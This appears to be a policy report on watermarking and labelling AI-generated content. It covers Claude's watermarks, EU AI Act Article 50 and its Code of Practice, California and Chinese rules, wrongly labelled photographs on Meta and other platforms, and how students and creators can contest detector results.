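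Such a watermark can survive a screenshot or re-recording that would strip signed metadata. But it holds much less information, and C2PA warns that people can sometimes remove or fake it. Using watermarks and signed metadata together covers some of the weaknesses of each. Claude attaches signed metadata but no watermark to image files such as PNG and JPG, so a screenshot of a picture made with Claude normally carries no mark from Anthropic.

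### What a result proves

Finding Claude's watermark in a text shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but Anthropic says this can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

A positive result could be misleading when a text has been translated. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English has done all the research and reasoning, but Claude chose every English word, so the whole essay carries the watermark. A detector would give much the same result if Claude had written the essay from scratch.

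When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the student's, and the corrections may be too few to detect. Suppose Claude chose 50 of the 200 words in the worked test. With the same 65 per cent rate for Claude's words, the text would average about 107 fits, and one unmarked text in seven scores that high. A student who asks only for spelling corrections is therefore unlikely to be flagged, but the risk grows if Claude rewrites whole sentences.

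Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that people may change a marked text, excerpt it or combine it with other material. If a student quotes a long answer from Claude and credits it, the quoted passage may still trigger the detector.

Brian Earp, Julian Savulescu and two colleagues argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026) that even if detection were perfect, the presence of AI-influenced text may reveal little about how much a person contributed intellectually. This is a good argument against treating a watermark as proof of cheating, except where the rules forbid any use of AI.

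A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Anthropic says text from Claude can test negative if it is short, has been heavily rewritten, was produced before the model had a watermark, or came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with non-default settings, which can weaken the watermark.

The text may also come from another company's model. About 190 organisations have signed the Code, but each provider that watermarks text uses its own method and keys, and there is no shared detector. A university that wanted to rule out AI would have to ask each provider, and every extra check adds a chance of error, as it does with style detectors. But at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 each, ten unrelated watermark detectors would together flag only about 3 honest essays in 10,000.

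The table compares marks with the two kinds of evidence universities already use. It lists watermarks and signed metadata separately because people check them in different ways.

| Evidence | What the accused can check | How people measure errors | What a negative means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | The source, next to their own text | Readers compare the passages and judge whether the overlap is improper | The software found no overlap in its store; the work may still be reworded or bought |
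| Style guess | At most a score and some highlighted sentences | Testers run the detector on texts of known origin, and the result holds only for similar texts | The text doesn't look like AI writing to this detector; someone may have disguised it |
| Mark: watermark | Nothing, without access to the provider's detector | The provider calculates the chance of an accidental fit, then tests it on unmarked text | The detector found no clear trace of one provider's key |
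| Mark: signed metadata | The record and its signature, with a free tool | The signature check either passes or fails; the remaining errors are false statements in the record | The file never had a record or has lost it |

### Who can run the check

Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata with Anthropic's free Content Checker. But the detector for Claude's text watermark is in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions. Businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output if the law requires them to. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) noted in late November that most people still couldn't test a text.

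A university can apply for access and check a student's essay, but the student has no obvious way to run the same check before submitting the essay or after being accused. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a person can challenge a wrong result only through the tools of the company that produced it.

Detection normally uses the same key as watermarking, and anyone who had the key could forge the mark, so providers have a reason to keep it secret. Anthropic could still let the public submit texts to its detector without revealing the key, and it says it plans to widen access. Researchers have also designed watermarks that anyone can verify with a public key but only the provider can create. Nemecek and colleagues suggest a middle course in which accredited outsiders would see the detector's score, not only its verdict.

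## What the marking and labelling laws require

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act governs whether providers must mark their output and who may check for the mark. The European Commission explains how it interprets the law in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026; "the Guidelines"), and the Code lists measures that companies can adopt to comply. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 50 means.

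The article imposes four duties. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and deployers must tell people when a system uses biometric data to infer their emotions or sort them into categories. The other two duties, marking and labelling, concern the origin of content.

### The provider's duty to mark

A provider whose AI system generates or alters audio, images, video or text must make sure both that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that people have a way to detect it. Marking and detection together must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission takes "reliable" to mean that the tools can tell the provider's AI content from other content under normal conditions, and "robust" to mean that they still can after ordinary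 changes or deliberate attacks. It gives no figure for either, so providers have no maximum false positive rate to meet.

The duty covers both free and paid systems. It also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. A company also becomes a provider if it modifies somebody else's system, for example with new training data, and offers it under its own name.

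The Commission exempts some output from marking, including single words, image captions and other very short sequences, messages that pass between machines without anyone seeing them, and source code with its comments. It also exempts strictly technical material that stays among a limited group of professionals inside a company. Exempting code makes little difference, since watermarks barely work in short programs.

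### Where editing ends and alteration begins

Two exceptions largely decide whose work gets a mark. A third covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. The first is for AI that only assists with standard editing, which the Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. The second is for AI that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Whether a change is substantial depends on the case, and the table shows some of the Commission's examples.

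| Content | No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling, minor stylistic polishing, translation, transcription | Summarising; rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Images | Minor cropping and colour correction, blurring faces, removing red-eye, colouring a black-and-white photograph | Replacing a face, changing a person's body shape or skin colour, adding or removing people so that the meaning changes |
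| Sound and video | Reducing noise, limited stabilisation, small changes of speed | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice, realistic video of events that never happened |

The line for text is hard to apply. Under the general definition, an edit goes too far if it materially affects the "meaning, style or intent" of the content, so a change of style alone might be enough. But in the example, the rewriting changes style, structure and meaning together. The abstracts that Karr and colleagues had Gemini polish could fall on either side, since the facts were the researchers' own but the style changes were perhaps not minor.

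If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the law doesn't require a mark on the translation. The translation still carries Claude's watermark, because the law's exceptions free a provider from the duty to mark but don't forbid marking. A university that finds the watermark therefore can't conclude that the law treats the essay as AI-generated.

Providers have a practical reason to mark more than they must. If someone asks an image editor to remove a passer-by from a holiday photograph, the edit probably changes nothing important, but in a news photograph the passer-by may be a witness. The software receives the same request in both cases and cannot reliably tell which picture will appear in a newspaper. Marking both is simpler and safer for the company than judging the meaning of every edit, so providers will probably mark a lot of work that the Commission would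 call standard editing.

### The deployer's duty to label

Few people will run a detector on what they see, so Article 50 also requires deployers to disclose two kinds of content in a way people can recognise without a special tool. The duty applies to professional use, so someone who makes a fake video for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. Neither is a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI.

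The first kind of content is the deepfake, an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic person who could plausibly exist counts even if no such person does. An AI video of a politician giving a speech and a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff are both deepfakes. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't one, because nobody would believe it. An advertisement showing a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape isn't one either, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car.

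Content can count as a deepfake even if the deployer didn't mean to deceive anyone. The deployer also can't assume an average viewer, because content may count as a deepfake if it would mislead children or elderly people who are likely to see it.

Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works need only a lighter disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. A film with a digitally de-aged actor could carry the notice in its credits, and an exhibition could print it on the leaflet. The Commission reads this exception strictly. A satirical picture of a politician qualifies, but a teleshopping video with simulated customers does not. The ordinary labelling rules also apply to deepfakes that both inform and entertain.

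The second kind is text that AI has generated or altered and that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, investor information on a listed company's website and a storm warning on social media. This category doesn't include fantasy novels, ordinary product descriptions or a chatbot's news summary that only one user sees. It also excludes a student's essay, because the student hands it to a lecturer and doesn't publish it. The marking duty still applies to the essay, because that duty covers the provider's output wherever it ends up.

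No label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has controlled it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system review the text is not enough. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

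This exception makes a named person or organisation answerable for the text, which may be more useful to a reader than a label. But it also means that an unlabelled article may be entirely machine-written. The review is also hard to verify. The Commission says that merely having an editorial policy does not count as review, yet under the Code, organisations outside the media need only keep such a policy, describe the staff and procedures behind it and name who is responsible. They don't have to document the review of each text, so an inspector who suspects that nobody checked a particular article may find little evidence either way.

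### Dates, fines and enforcers

Deployers have had to label since 2 August 2026, because the grace period in the European Union's amending regulation, which ended on 2 December, covered only marking. Content that AI systems produced before 2 August does not need a mark, and deployers need not go back and label old deepfakes, but a text generated before that date and published after it does need a label. A large amount of unmarked AI content will therefore legally stay in circulation.

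The AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally enforces the rules where the same company or group makes both the AI model and the system built on it, as Anthropic does with Claude. It also covers AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other providers and nearly all deployers, including a local newspaper that publishes an unlabelled deepfake. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules may complain to these authorities.

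The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, and a start-up with €2 million could face up to €60,000. The AI Office can also demand daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover from a company that ignores its orders.

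Before the AI Office finds against a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it intends to do. The company has a right to see the file, apart from confidential material, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. By contrast, some of the students whose cases appear earlier went into a hearing without having seen the evidence against them.

### The Code's status and signatories

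Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* in a process organised by the AI Office. The Code sets out one group of measures for providers and another for deployers. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. The authorities will focus on whether signatories have kept to it.

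Despite this approval, the Code creates no presumption under the amending regulation that a company complies with the law, and its drafters write that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own measures are good enough. The Commission expects the company to compare them with the Code's and warns that it may send the company more requests for information. Companies that don't sign will therefore probably still be judged against the Code.

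The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the marking section. The image generator Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, though Article 50 binds any of them that offers its systems in the EU. Signatories of the labelling section include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and many small advertising agencies, but few well-known news publishers. Publishers have less need to sign because their editorial procedures already let them use the exception for reviewed text.

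### Two layers of marking, and one for plain text

Signatories must use both signed metadata and a watermark for audio, images, video, and text in files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs or Word documents. The drafters asked for both because they found that no single technique meets all four legal requirements for content that spreads online.

Plain text, such as an answer in a chat window, can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The Code requires one for texts of more than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, current techniques reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, though the detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested missed most watermarked passages that long. The threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a required watermark will be detected.

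A provider may use one technique instead of two if it can prove that one works as well as two. Claude's PNG and JPG images carry no watermark, so they appear to fall one technique short of what a signatory must use, unless Anthropic can supply that proof or the images qualify for an exception.

Providers may also keep fingerprints or exact copies of their system's output. The Code calls keeping exact copies logging. A provider could then search its logs for the wording of a submitted essay. This is text matching with the provider's output as the database, and an accused student could inspect the match. But the provider would have to store what its system wrote for millions of people, many of whom ask about private matters. The Code makes logging optional and doesn't accept it as a substitute for marks.

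### Who may use the detectors

Signatories must offer a free detector. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but they may never charge schools, universities, researchers, journalists, fact-checkers or public authorities. If the general public may come across the content, the detector must normally be open to them.

As an exception, providers may limit detection of watermarks in plain text, which are less reliable, to verified experts with a legitimate need, including educational organisations. This allows Anthropic to keep its detector for Claude's text watermark in private preview. The drafters worried that the public would misread uncertain results. Similarity scores make that a fair concern, but lecturers misread those scores as well. The restriction may last only until better methods become standard.

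The result of a check must show, as far as technically possible, whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, the provider must also supply the result as a signed file with the time of the check and a hash that links it to the exact text. In a misconduct hearing, both sides could then be sure which text was tested and when. Turnitin's AI score offers less certainty because it can change after an update.

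### The Code's view of detection without marks

A provider may add what the Code calls forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI origin in the content itself when no mark is present. AI-text detectors do this for writing. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that such methods were "not deemed mature enough" to meet Article 50's requirements. Signatories can use them only as a supplement and may keep the results from the general public.

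This judgement covers images, sound and video as well as text, and the legal standard it applies includes robustness to attack. It does not show that detectors such as Pangram often accuse innocent people. The weakness that matters most under Article 50 is that detectors miss texts after a new model comes out or a humaniser rewrites the work. Still, a university that relies on a style detector is using a kind of evidence that the EU's experts would not accept from an AI company as proof of compliance.

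### Labels and the EU icons

For visible labels, the Code requires the letters "AI" as the main element, normally in English. The AI Office has designed free icons. One has "AI" and "generated", another has "AI" and "modified", and a third has only "AI", so that a deployer can add further information. Companies may use their own design if it follows the same rules. In tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified". The choice between "generated" and "modified" matters to a photographer who has used AI to repair one corner of a picture and doesn't want readers to think AI made all of it.

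The label must be visible without a click. On a video, it should appear at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people join late or share clips. A sound recording starts with a spoken notice, and a published text carries the label near the headline or at the top. Signatories are also encouraged to let people report missing or wrong labels.

Bontcheva and colleagues stress that the label indicates that content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. An accurate storm warning therefore needs a label if a machine wrote it and nobody reviewed it, but a false rumour typed by a person does not.

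### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, takes effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It applies to providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free public detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help universities check essays. From 2027, large online platforms must check uploads for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove that data.

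China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which four government bodies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 and also cover text. Chatbots and other services whose output could confuse people must add a visible or audible label, and providers must record the AI origin in the file's metadata. People who post AI content must declare it, so the rules apply to private individuals, whom Article 50 of the EU AI Act largely does not cover.

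Chinese platforms must label uploads according to the evidence that they are AI-generated. If the metadata shows that a file is AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the file AI-generated, the label says that it may be. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI generation, it must label the file as suspected AI-generated content.

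| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video from large providers | All types of content, in the file's metadata |
| Visible labels | Deployers label deepfakes and some unreviewed text | Providers give users the option | Services label output that could confuse people; users declare what they post |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | From 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data and show it | Must check metadata and users' declarations, and look for other traces |
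| Content without a mark or declaration | No duty under the AI Act to judge it | No duty to judge it | "Suspected" label if the platform finds traces |

### Marks at the source or judgement by the platform

The European and Californian laws rely on marks that providers add when content is generated, and they don't require anyone to guess whether an unmarked file is AI-generated. The drawback is that a great deal of AI content will go unlabelled because it has lost its marks or never had any.

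The Chinese rules start with marks too, but they also make platforms judge content that has none. Of the three sets of rules, these come closest to plagiarism screening, since a company checks everyone's uploads and flags some based on its own assessment. The three wordings improve on a similarity score because they give readers some indication of how strong the evidence is, and "suspected" accurately describes a flag.

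A "suspected" label may still be wrong very often, and a platform should trust its own detection less as marking improves, because fewer of the unmarked uploads will be AI-made. Suppose a platform checks a million uploads that carry no mark or declaration, using a tool that detects 80 per cent of AI content and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If 200,000 of the uploads are AI-made, the tool flags 160,000 of them and 8,000 genuine ones, so about one "suspected" label in 21 is wrong. If better marking leaves only 10,000 AI-made uploads among the million, the tool flags 8,000 of them and 9,900 genuine ones, so more than half of the labels are wrong.

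EU law leaves some room for such guesses. Platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers, so the AI Act merely encourages them to preserve marks. But the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks such as disinformation. Its list of possible measures includes prominent markings on images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, whatever tool made them. A picture faked by hand in ordinary editing software has no AI mark to read, so a platform that wanted to label it would have to judge from the picture whether it was fake.

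## Wrong labels and the right to contest them

A company that faces a fine under Article 50 can see the case file and challenge the fine in court. A photographer whose genuine picture carries an AI label has no such procedure, and a student whose essay tests positive for a watermark has only the procedure the university offers. Mistakes can start with a provider's tool that marks work a person mostly made, or with a platform that turns the mark into a label overstating AI's role. A lecturer with access to a detector may then treat a positive result as proof of cheating.

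### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In February 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, recommended that the company label AI-altered media that could mislead people instead of removing it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains that the company began labelling a wider range of images, video and audio that May. It applied labels when people declared that they were uploading AI content, or when its systems found industry-standard AI indicators in an image. Heise's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* identifies these indicators as metadata based on the C2PA and International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) standards.

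Photographers soon found "Made with AI" on real pictures. Peter Yan publicly asked the head of Instagram why a photograph of Mount Fuji had the label, and said the only editing was cleaning up some spots in Photoshop. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) shows that the label could appear after an editor removed one speck of dust from a street scene in Istanbul with Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that replaces part of a picture with AI-generated pixels.

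Eric Paré makes pictures by moving lights during a long exposure, and Instagram put its "Made with AI" label on his photographs from the salt flats of Bolivia. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024), Paré had also posted a photo of the camera's screen showing the shot. Creative Bloq, a design website, quotes a Reddit user who said Instagram labelled their own drawing as AI after they added some text to it in Photoshop without using AI.

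Meta's AI label also appeared on a basketball photograph by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. The Verge's *Meta is incorrectly marking real photos as ‘Made by AI’* reports that Souza tried to untick the label and couldn't, although Creative Bloq reports that users could turn it off. The label later disappeared from his picture. Heise found photorealistic AI images on the platform with no label at all.

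People outside Meta could not work out what triggered Instagram's "Made with AI" label. Some users reported that Generative Fill did not, according to PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags* (2024). Meta replied that it was considering the feedback, and then changed the wording to "AI info". Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* quotes Meta's explanation that retouching tools and other minor uses of AI had left industry-standard AI indicators in the files.

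In the dust-speck case, the metadata showed that somebody had used an AI tool on the file, and Meta read it correctly. Meta's mistake was to label the picture "Made with AI", which most people would take to mean that the whole picture was artificial. Lecturers make a similar mistake when they see a correct text match and call it plagiarism. A lower false positive rate would not have prevented Meta's mistake, because the software was right that an AI tool had been used.

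The new wording is less likely to be wrong, but it tells people less because it covers both a photograph with one speck removed and a scene that never happened. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* questions whether this is any better for photographers, since the label still appears on images where Meta detects the use of AI.

More detailed marks would solve more of the problem. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record what their system did to a file, such as removing an object, and encourage deployers to tell the public what changed, but both measures are optional. The European Commission counts removing dust spots left by a dirty lens or sensor as standard editing, which needs no mark. Providers may still mark such edits, so removing a dust spot could lead to an AI label under the new rules too.

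### Mistakes on other platforms

The same file can get different labels on different sites. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram apparently reads IPTC's metadata but not C2PA's, that LinkedIn does the opposite, and that only Pinterest seems to check both. A photographer may therefore have to contest a label on one platform that never appeared on another.

Contributors to Adobe Stock, which sells pictures and videos, have complained that it rejected their work after wrongly judging it to be AI-generated. In *Incorrect AI Label on Manually Created Videos* (2025), a post on Adobe's forum, a contributor complains that the service labelled two videos as AI-generated and rejected them. The contributor had made them without AI in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and could find no appeal form. In *My image is not generative Ai but it's rejected* (2026), another contributor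 describes a 3D rendering that Adobe Stock rejected because it had no AI label. The contributor wondered whether falsely declaring it as AI would be the easiest way to get it accepted.

A third contributor, in *Rejection due to not tagged as AI generated*, had received this kind of rejection "quite often". The contributor would write to support, list the editing tools used and ask for a new review, and within days Adobe would either accept the file or give the correct reason for rejecting it. These are individual complaints, which show that mistakes happen but not how often. According to one reply on the forum, human moderators reject work that merely resembles AI output, so people who judge by appearance can make the same mistakes as a style detector.

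YouTube started labelling videos automatically in May 2026. If a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and the system detects significant photorealistic AI content, it adds a label. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) says that creators can correct a wrong label themselves by changing the disclosure in their account. They can't do this if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if C2PA metadata shows that it is fully AI-generated, among other cases. This is sensible, because creators can correct the system's guesses, and labels are permanent mainly when there is a record of how the video was made. Dishonest creators can also remove correct labels, but that harms viewers less than a system in which honest creators have to prove their innocence.

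Style-based judgements are spreading to other sites. Axios reports that the newsletter platform Substack has built in Pangram's detectors and that LinkedIn is testing a "seems like AI slop" button. In the tests described earlier, Pangram hardly ever flagged unaided human writing, but it flagged most of the abstracts that AI had only polished. A newsletter writer who uses AI to tidy up a draft could be flagged just as a student could, but would have no misconduct office to answer to.

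### What a label does to belief

A survey experiment with 1,354 participants tested how AI labels affect people's ability to recognise misinformation. As intended, the labels made participants less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But they also made participants more hesitant to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

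People apparently treated the label as a judgement on the claim, although it describes only the picture. If so, a wrong label on a genuine photograph would make a true report harder to believe, because readers see the same words whether the label is right or wrong. The experiment labelled images that really were AI-generated, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one when readers cannot check the picture any other way.

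The harm could be serious for a news photographer. Suppose someone photographs police beating a protester, removes a speck of dust with an AI tool, and the photo gets an AI label. The police can then cite the label when they deny the beating. For artists the damage is more personal, since the label suggests that they didn't do the work. The experiment measured belief in claims, not trust in the person who posted them or how often people shared the post, and the complaints from 2024 don't show whether anyone lost followers or commissions.

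### What the Code offers

In the Code's section for deployers, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to let people report missing or incorrect labels, but don't require it. Signatories must review any substantiated report they receive and remedy any breach of the labelling duty without undue delay. Signatories who regularly publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest must also have a process for preventing missing and incorrect labels.

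Article 50 protects viewers better than it protects creators. It requires labels on certain AI content but doesn't forbid them on human work. A newspaper that leaves a deepfake unlabelled breaks the rule and has to add the label. If it puts an AI label on a freelancer's genuine photograph, it has to review a complaint but may not have to remove the label, because mislabelling human work doesn't obviously break the rule.

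The Code also covers few of the places where wrong labels appear. A platform that only passes on other people's posts is not a deployer, so the section on labelling does not apply to its labels on those posts. Providers that sign the Code must act on substantiated reports that their marking or detection falls short. Someone whose own writing is flagged as AI-generated could get the provider to improve its detector, but the Code gives them no right to a decision in their own case.

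### Does the Digital Services Act apply?

The Digital Services Act has the remedies that the Code lacks, but they depend on what a platform has done to the content. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user's content because it considers the content illegal or against its terms must give the user reasons. Restrictions include removing a post, making it less visible, stopping payments and suspending an account. The platform must state the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools.

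Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding. Small platforms are generally exempt from both articles.

The Act does not say whether an AI label alone is a restriction. A label leaves the post in place, and YouTube says that a label alone does not change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. But the European Commission's public database of these statements of reasons lists labelled content as a type of visibility restriction, which suggests that a label can count as a restriction.

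Even then, the user is entitled to a statement of reasons only if the platform acted because the content was illegal or against its terms. YouTube requires creators to declare realistic AI content, so an automatic label on an undeclared video could imply that the creator broke this rule. A label that Meta adds only because it found metadata implies no breach, so the user's case for a statement of reasons is weaker.

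Whether a creator can contest a label is clearer when the label has consequences. If a platform's terms restrict AI-generated videos and it hides a genuine video after wrongly labelling it AI-generated, the creator should get reasons and a way to complain. Snap's decision to stop promoting AI video in its main feed is a less clear case, because the company could call it an editorial choice rather than a penalty for breaking its terms.

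### A watermark detector in the classroom

Universities are the hardest case because they can punish students and may have a text-watermark detector that the students can't use. Even a correct result doesn't show whether Claude wrote an essay or only translated it.

Suppose 10,000 students hand in essays at a university that allows AI translation and rewriting. Claude wrote 500 of the essays against the rules, and it translated or rewrote another 1,000 with permission. If the detector finds the watermark in 80 per cent of both groups and never flags an essay without one, it flags 400 forbidden essays and 800 permitted ones. Two-thirds of the flagged students did nothing wrong. A more sensitive detector would flag more students in both groups, but the proportion would stay the same.

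Lecturers also can't base an accusation on the AI Act. The European Commission cites students using AI to write homework as an example of personal, non-professional use, so the students are not deployers and have no duty to label their essays. Whether they cheated depends entirely on the university's rules.

### The high-risk category

The AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests. According to Limante (2026), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, the rules for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027 under the amended timetable. Providers will have to meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Institutions will have to train staff and keep logs, and may have to inform the people affected.

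Checks on submitted essays will probably fall outside this category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits it to controlled tests, such as supervised written or oral exams. It excludes plagiarism checks on homework and essays because students usually write these unsupervised and the check comes after submission. The same reasoning applies to AI-text detectors and watermark detectors. A simple watermark test may not even be an AI system, since it can consist of counting word choices and calculating a probability.

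This is odd when compared with grading. Under the draft, software that proposes a mark for an essay that counts towards the final grade is high-risk, because it can affect a student's education. A detector whose flag leads a lecturer to replace that mark with a zero is not high-risk, although its effect is much larger. The distinction makes sense if the detector only starts an inquiry, but some instructors at Washington State University submitted detector results with no other evidence.

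Products that record how students write come closer to the high-risk category. The draft lists keystroke analysis and screen monitoring as typical technologies and covers remote and online tests. A monitored writing environment might therefore be high-risk in a supervised exam but exempt for an essay written at home, even though it collects the same data in both cases.

The draft also exempts AI used in the exam room to confirm or deny a human supervisor's existing suspicion of a student, because the European Commission treats the system as improving a completed human activity. But the supervisor is already looking for support for that suspicion, and may take a report that the student's behaviour is "consistent with cheating" as independent confirmation even if it rests on the same nervous movements that prompted the suspicion. The draft was open to consultation, and this example should be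 changed.

Article 86 of the AI Act will let people ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The right will apply only to decisions based on high-risk systems, with some kinds excluded, so students won't have it if a detector isn't classed as high-risk.

### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whatever category the tool is in. In 2017, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, the Court of Justice ruled that exam answers and an examiner's comments on them are personal data. A detector's result on a named student's essay is very likely personal data too, so the student can normally ask the university for a copy.

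The student can also demand the correction of inaccurate data, but this may not help much, because a record such as "The test found 130 fits out of 200" can be accurate even if the student wrote the text honestly and had Claude translate it. The student would have to challenge the conclusion drawn from the test, such as a note in the file that AI wrote the essay.

Article 22 of the GDPR is more useful because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. That could weaken a university's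 argument that Article 22 doesn't apply because a lecturer or panel makes the decision.

A university that punishes students because of a detector's score looks similar, although the court ruled on credit, not exams. A panel that reads drafts, questions the student and is prepared to reject the score would avoid this problem. The GDPR therefore gives universities in the EU a legal reason to hold the kind of hearing that Awdry recommends.

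The new rules also limit what a detector's provider may do with an essay. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to use uploaded content essentially only for detection and then delete it immediately, whereas Turnitin has built its business on keeping papers. The European Commission adds that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. A watermark that identified individual customers would conflict with this.

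The table compares the elements of a fair procedure with what EU law gives someone who contests a result.

| Element | Platform's label on a genuine picture | University's check for a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Required by the Digital Services Act if the label counts as a restriction | Depends on the university's rules |
| Access to the evidence | Anyone can read signed metadata, but not a platform's own classifier | The student can request the result under the GDPR but may not be able to repeat the test |
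| Chance to answer first | None; the label appears before any complaint | Depends on the university's rules |
| Human decision-maker | Required for complaints under the Digital Services Act | Required by the GDPR in some cases if the result alone decides |
| Outside review | A certified body, whose decision isn't binding, or a court | An ombudsman or court, depending on the country |

Marking and labelling rules provide few of these protections. Most come from older laws or from universities' own rules, and universities such as Adelphi have broken theirs.

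### "A label is information, not a penalty"

Platforms could object that all this treats a label like a conviction. A label carries no fine and removes no content, and the Code's drafters stress that it doesn't indicate whether content is trustworthy. Platforms handle far too many uploads to hold a hearing before applying each label. If every label came with the safeguards of a misconduct case, platforms would label less, and more people would mistake deepfakes for real recordings.

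This is a good argument against hearings, but a label that is only information should still be accurate, and a platform can correct it with little effort. YouTube lets creators correct labels themselves in most cases, so a platform doesn't need a large appeals department to fix its guesses. For labels based on metadata, the simplest remedy is more precise wording. "Edited with AI: small object removed" would have satisfied many of the photographers who complained about "Made with AI".

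The argument no longer works once a label has consequences. Adobe Stock's contributors lost the chance to sell their work, and a video that a platform stops recommending loses viewers. The people affected need reasons and a review by a person, even if the platform describes the label as neutral. The safeguards should depend on how the label affects them, because the same metadata can produce a small notice on one site and a rejection on another.

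At a university, the lecturer who reads the detector's result can also fail the student. Providers could reduce the risk of a student failing because of a wrong label by letting students test their own essays, but this would also make it easier to rewrite a text until the watermark disappears. Until providers allow such tests, a university that uses a watermark detector should show the student the signed result, ask how they used AI and compare the answer with what the assignment allowed.

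## Missing marks, evasion and the providers' incentives

A photographer whose genuine picture is labelled as AI has a reason to complain. Hardly anyone complains about a missing label, because viewers don't know that one should be there and the person who posted the content may not want one. Plagiarism software mostly caught students who pasted text carelessly and missed those who reworded it or paid someone else to write their work. The marking rules will probably also miss people determined to evade them, and tests of social media platforms suggest that they will miss many who made no effort to hide anything.

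### Where marks will be missing

Some AI systems don't mark their output. In August 2026 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote in GeekWire that text from the chatbot Grok carried no watermark. The EU's grace period for existing systems has since ended, so long answers from Grok without a mark would now generally break EU law.

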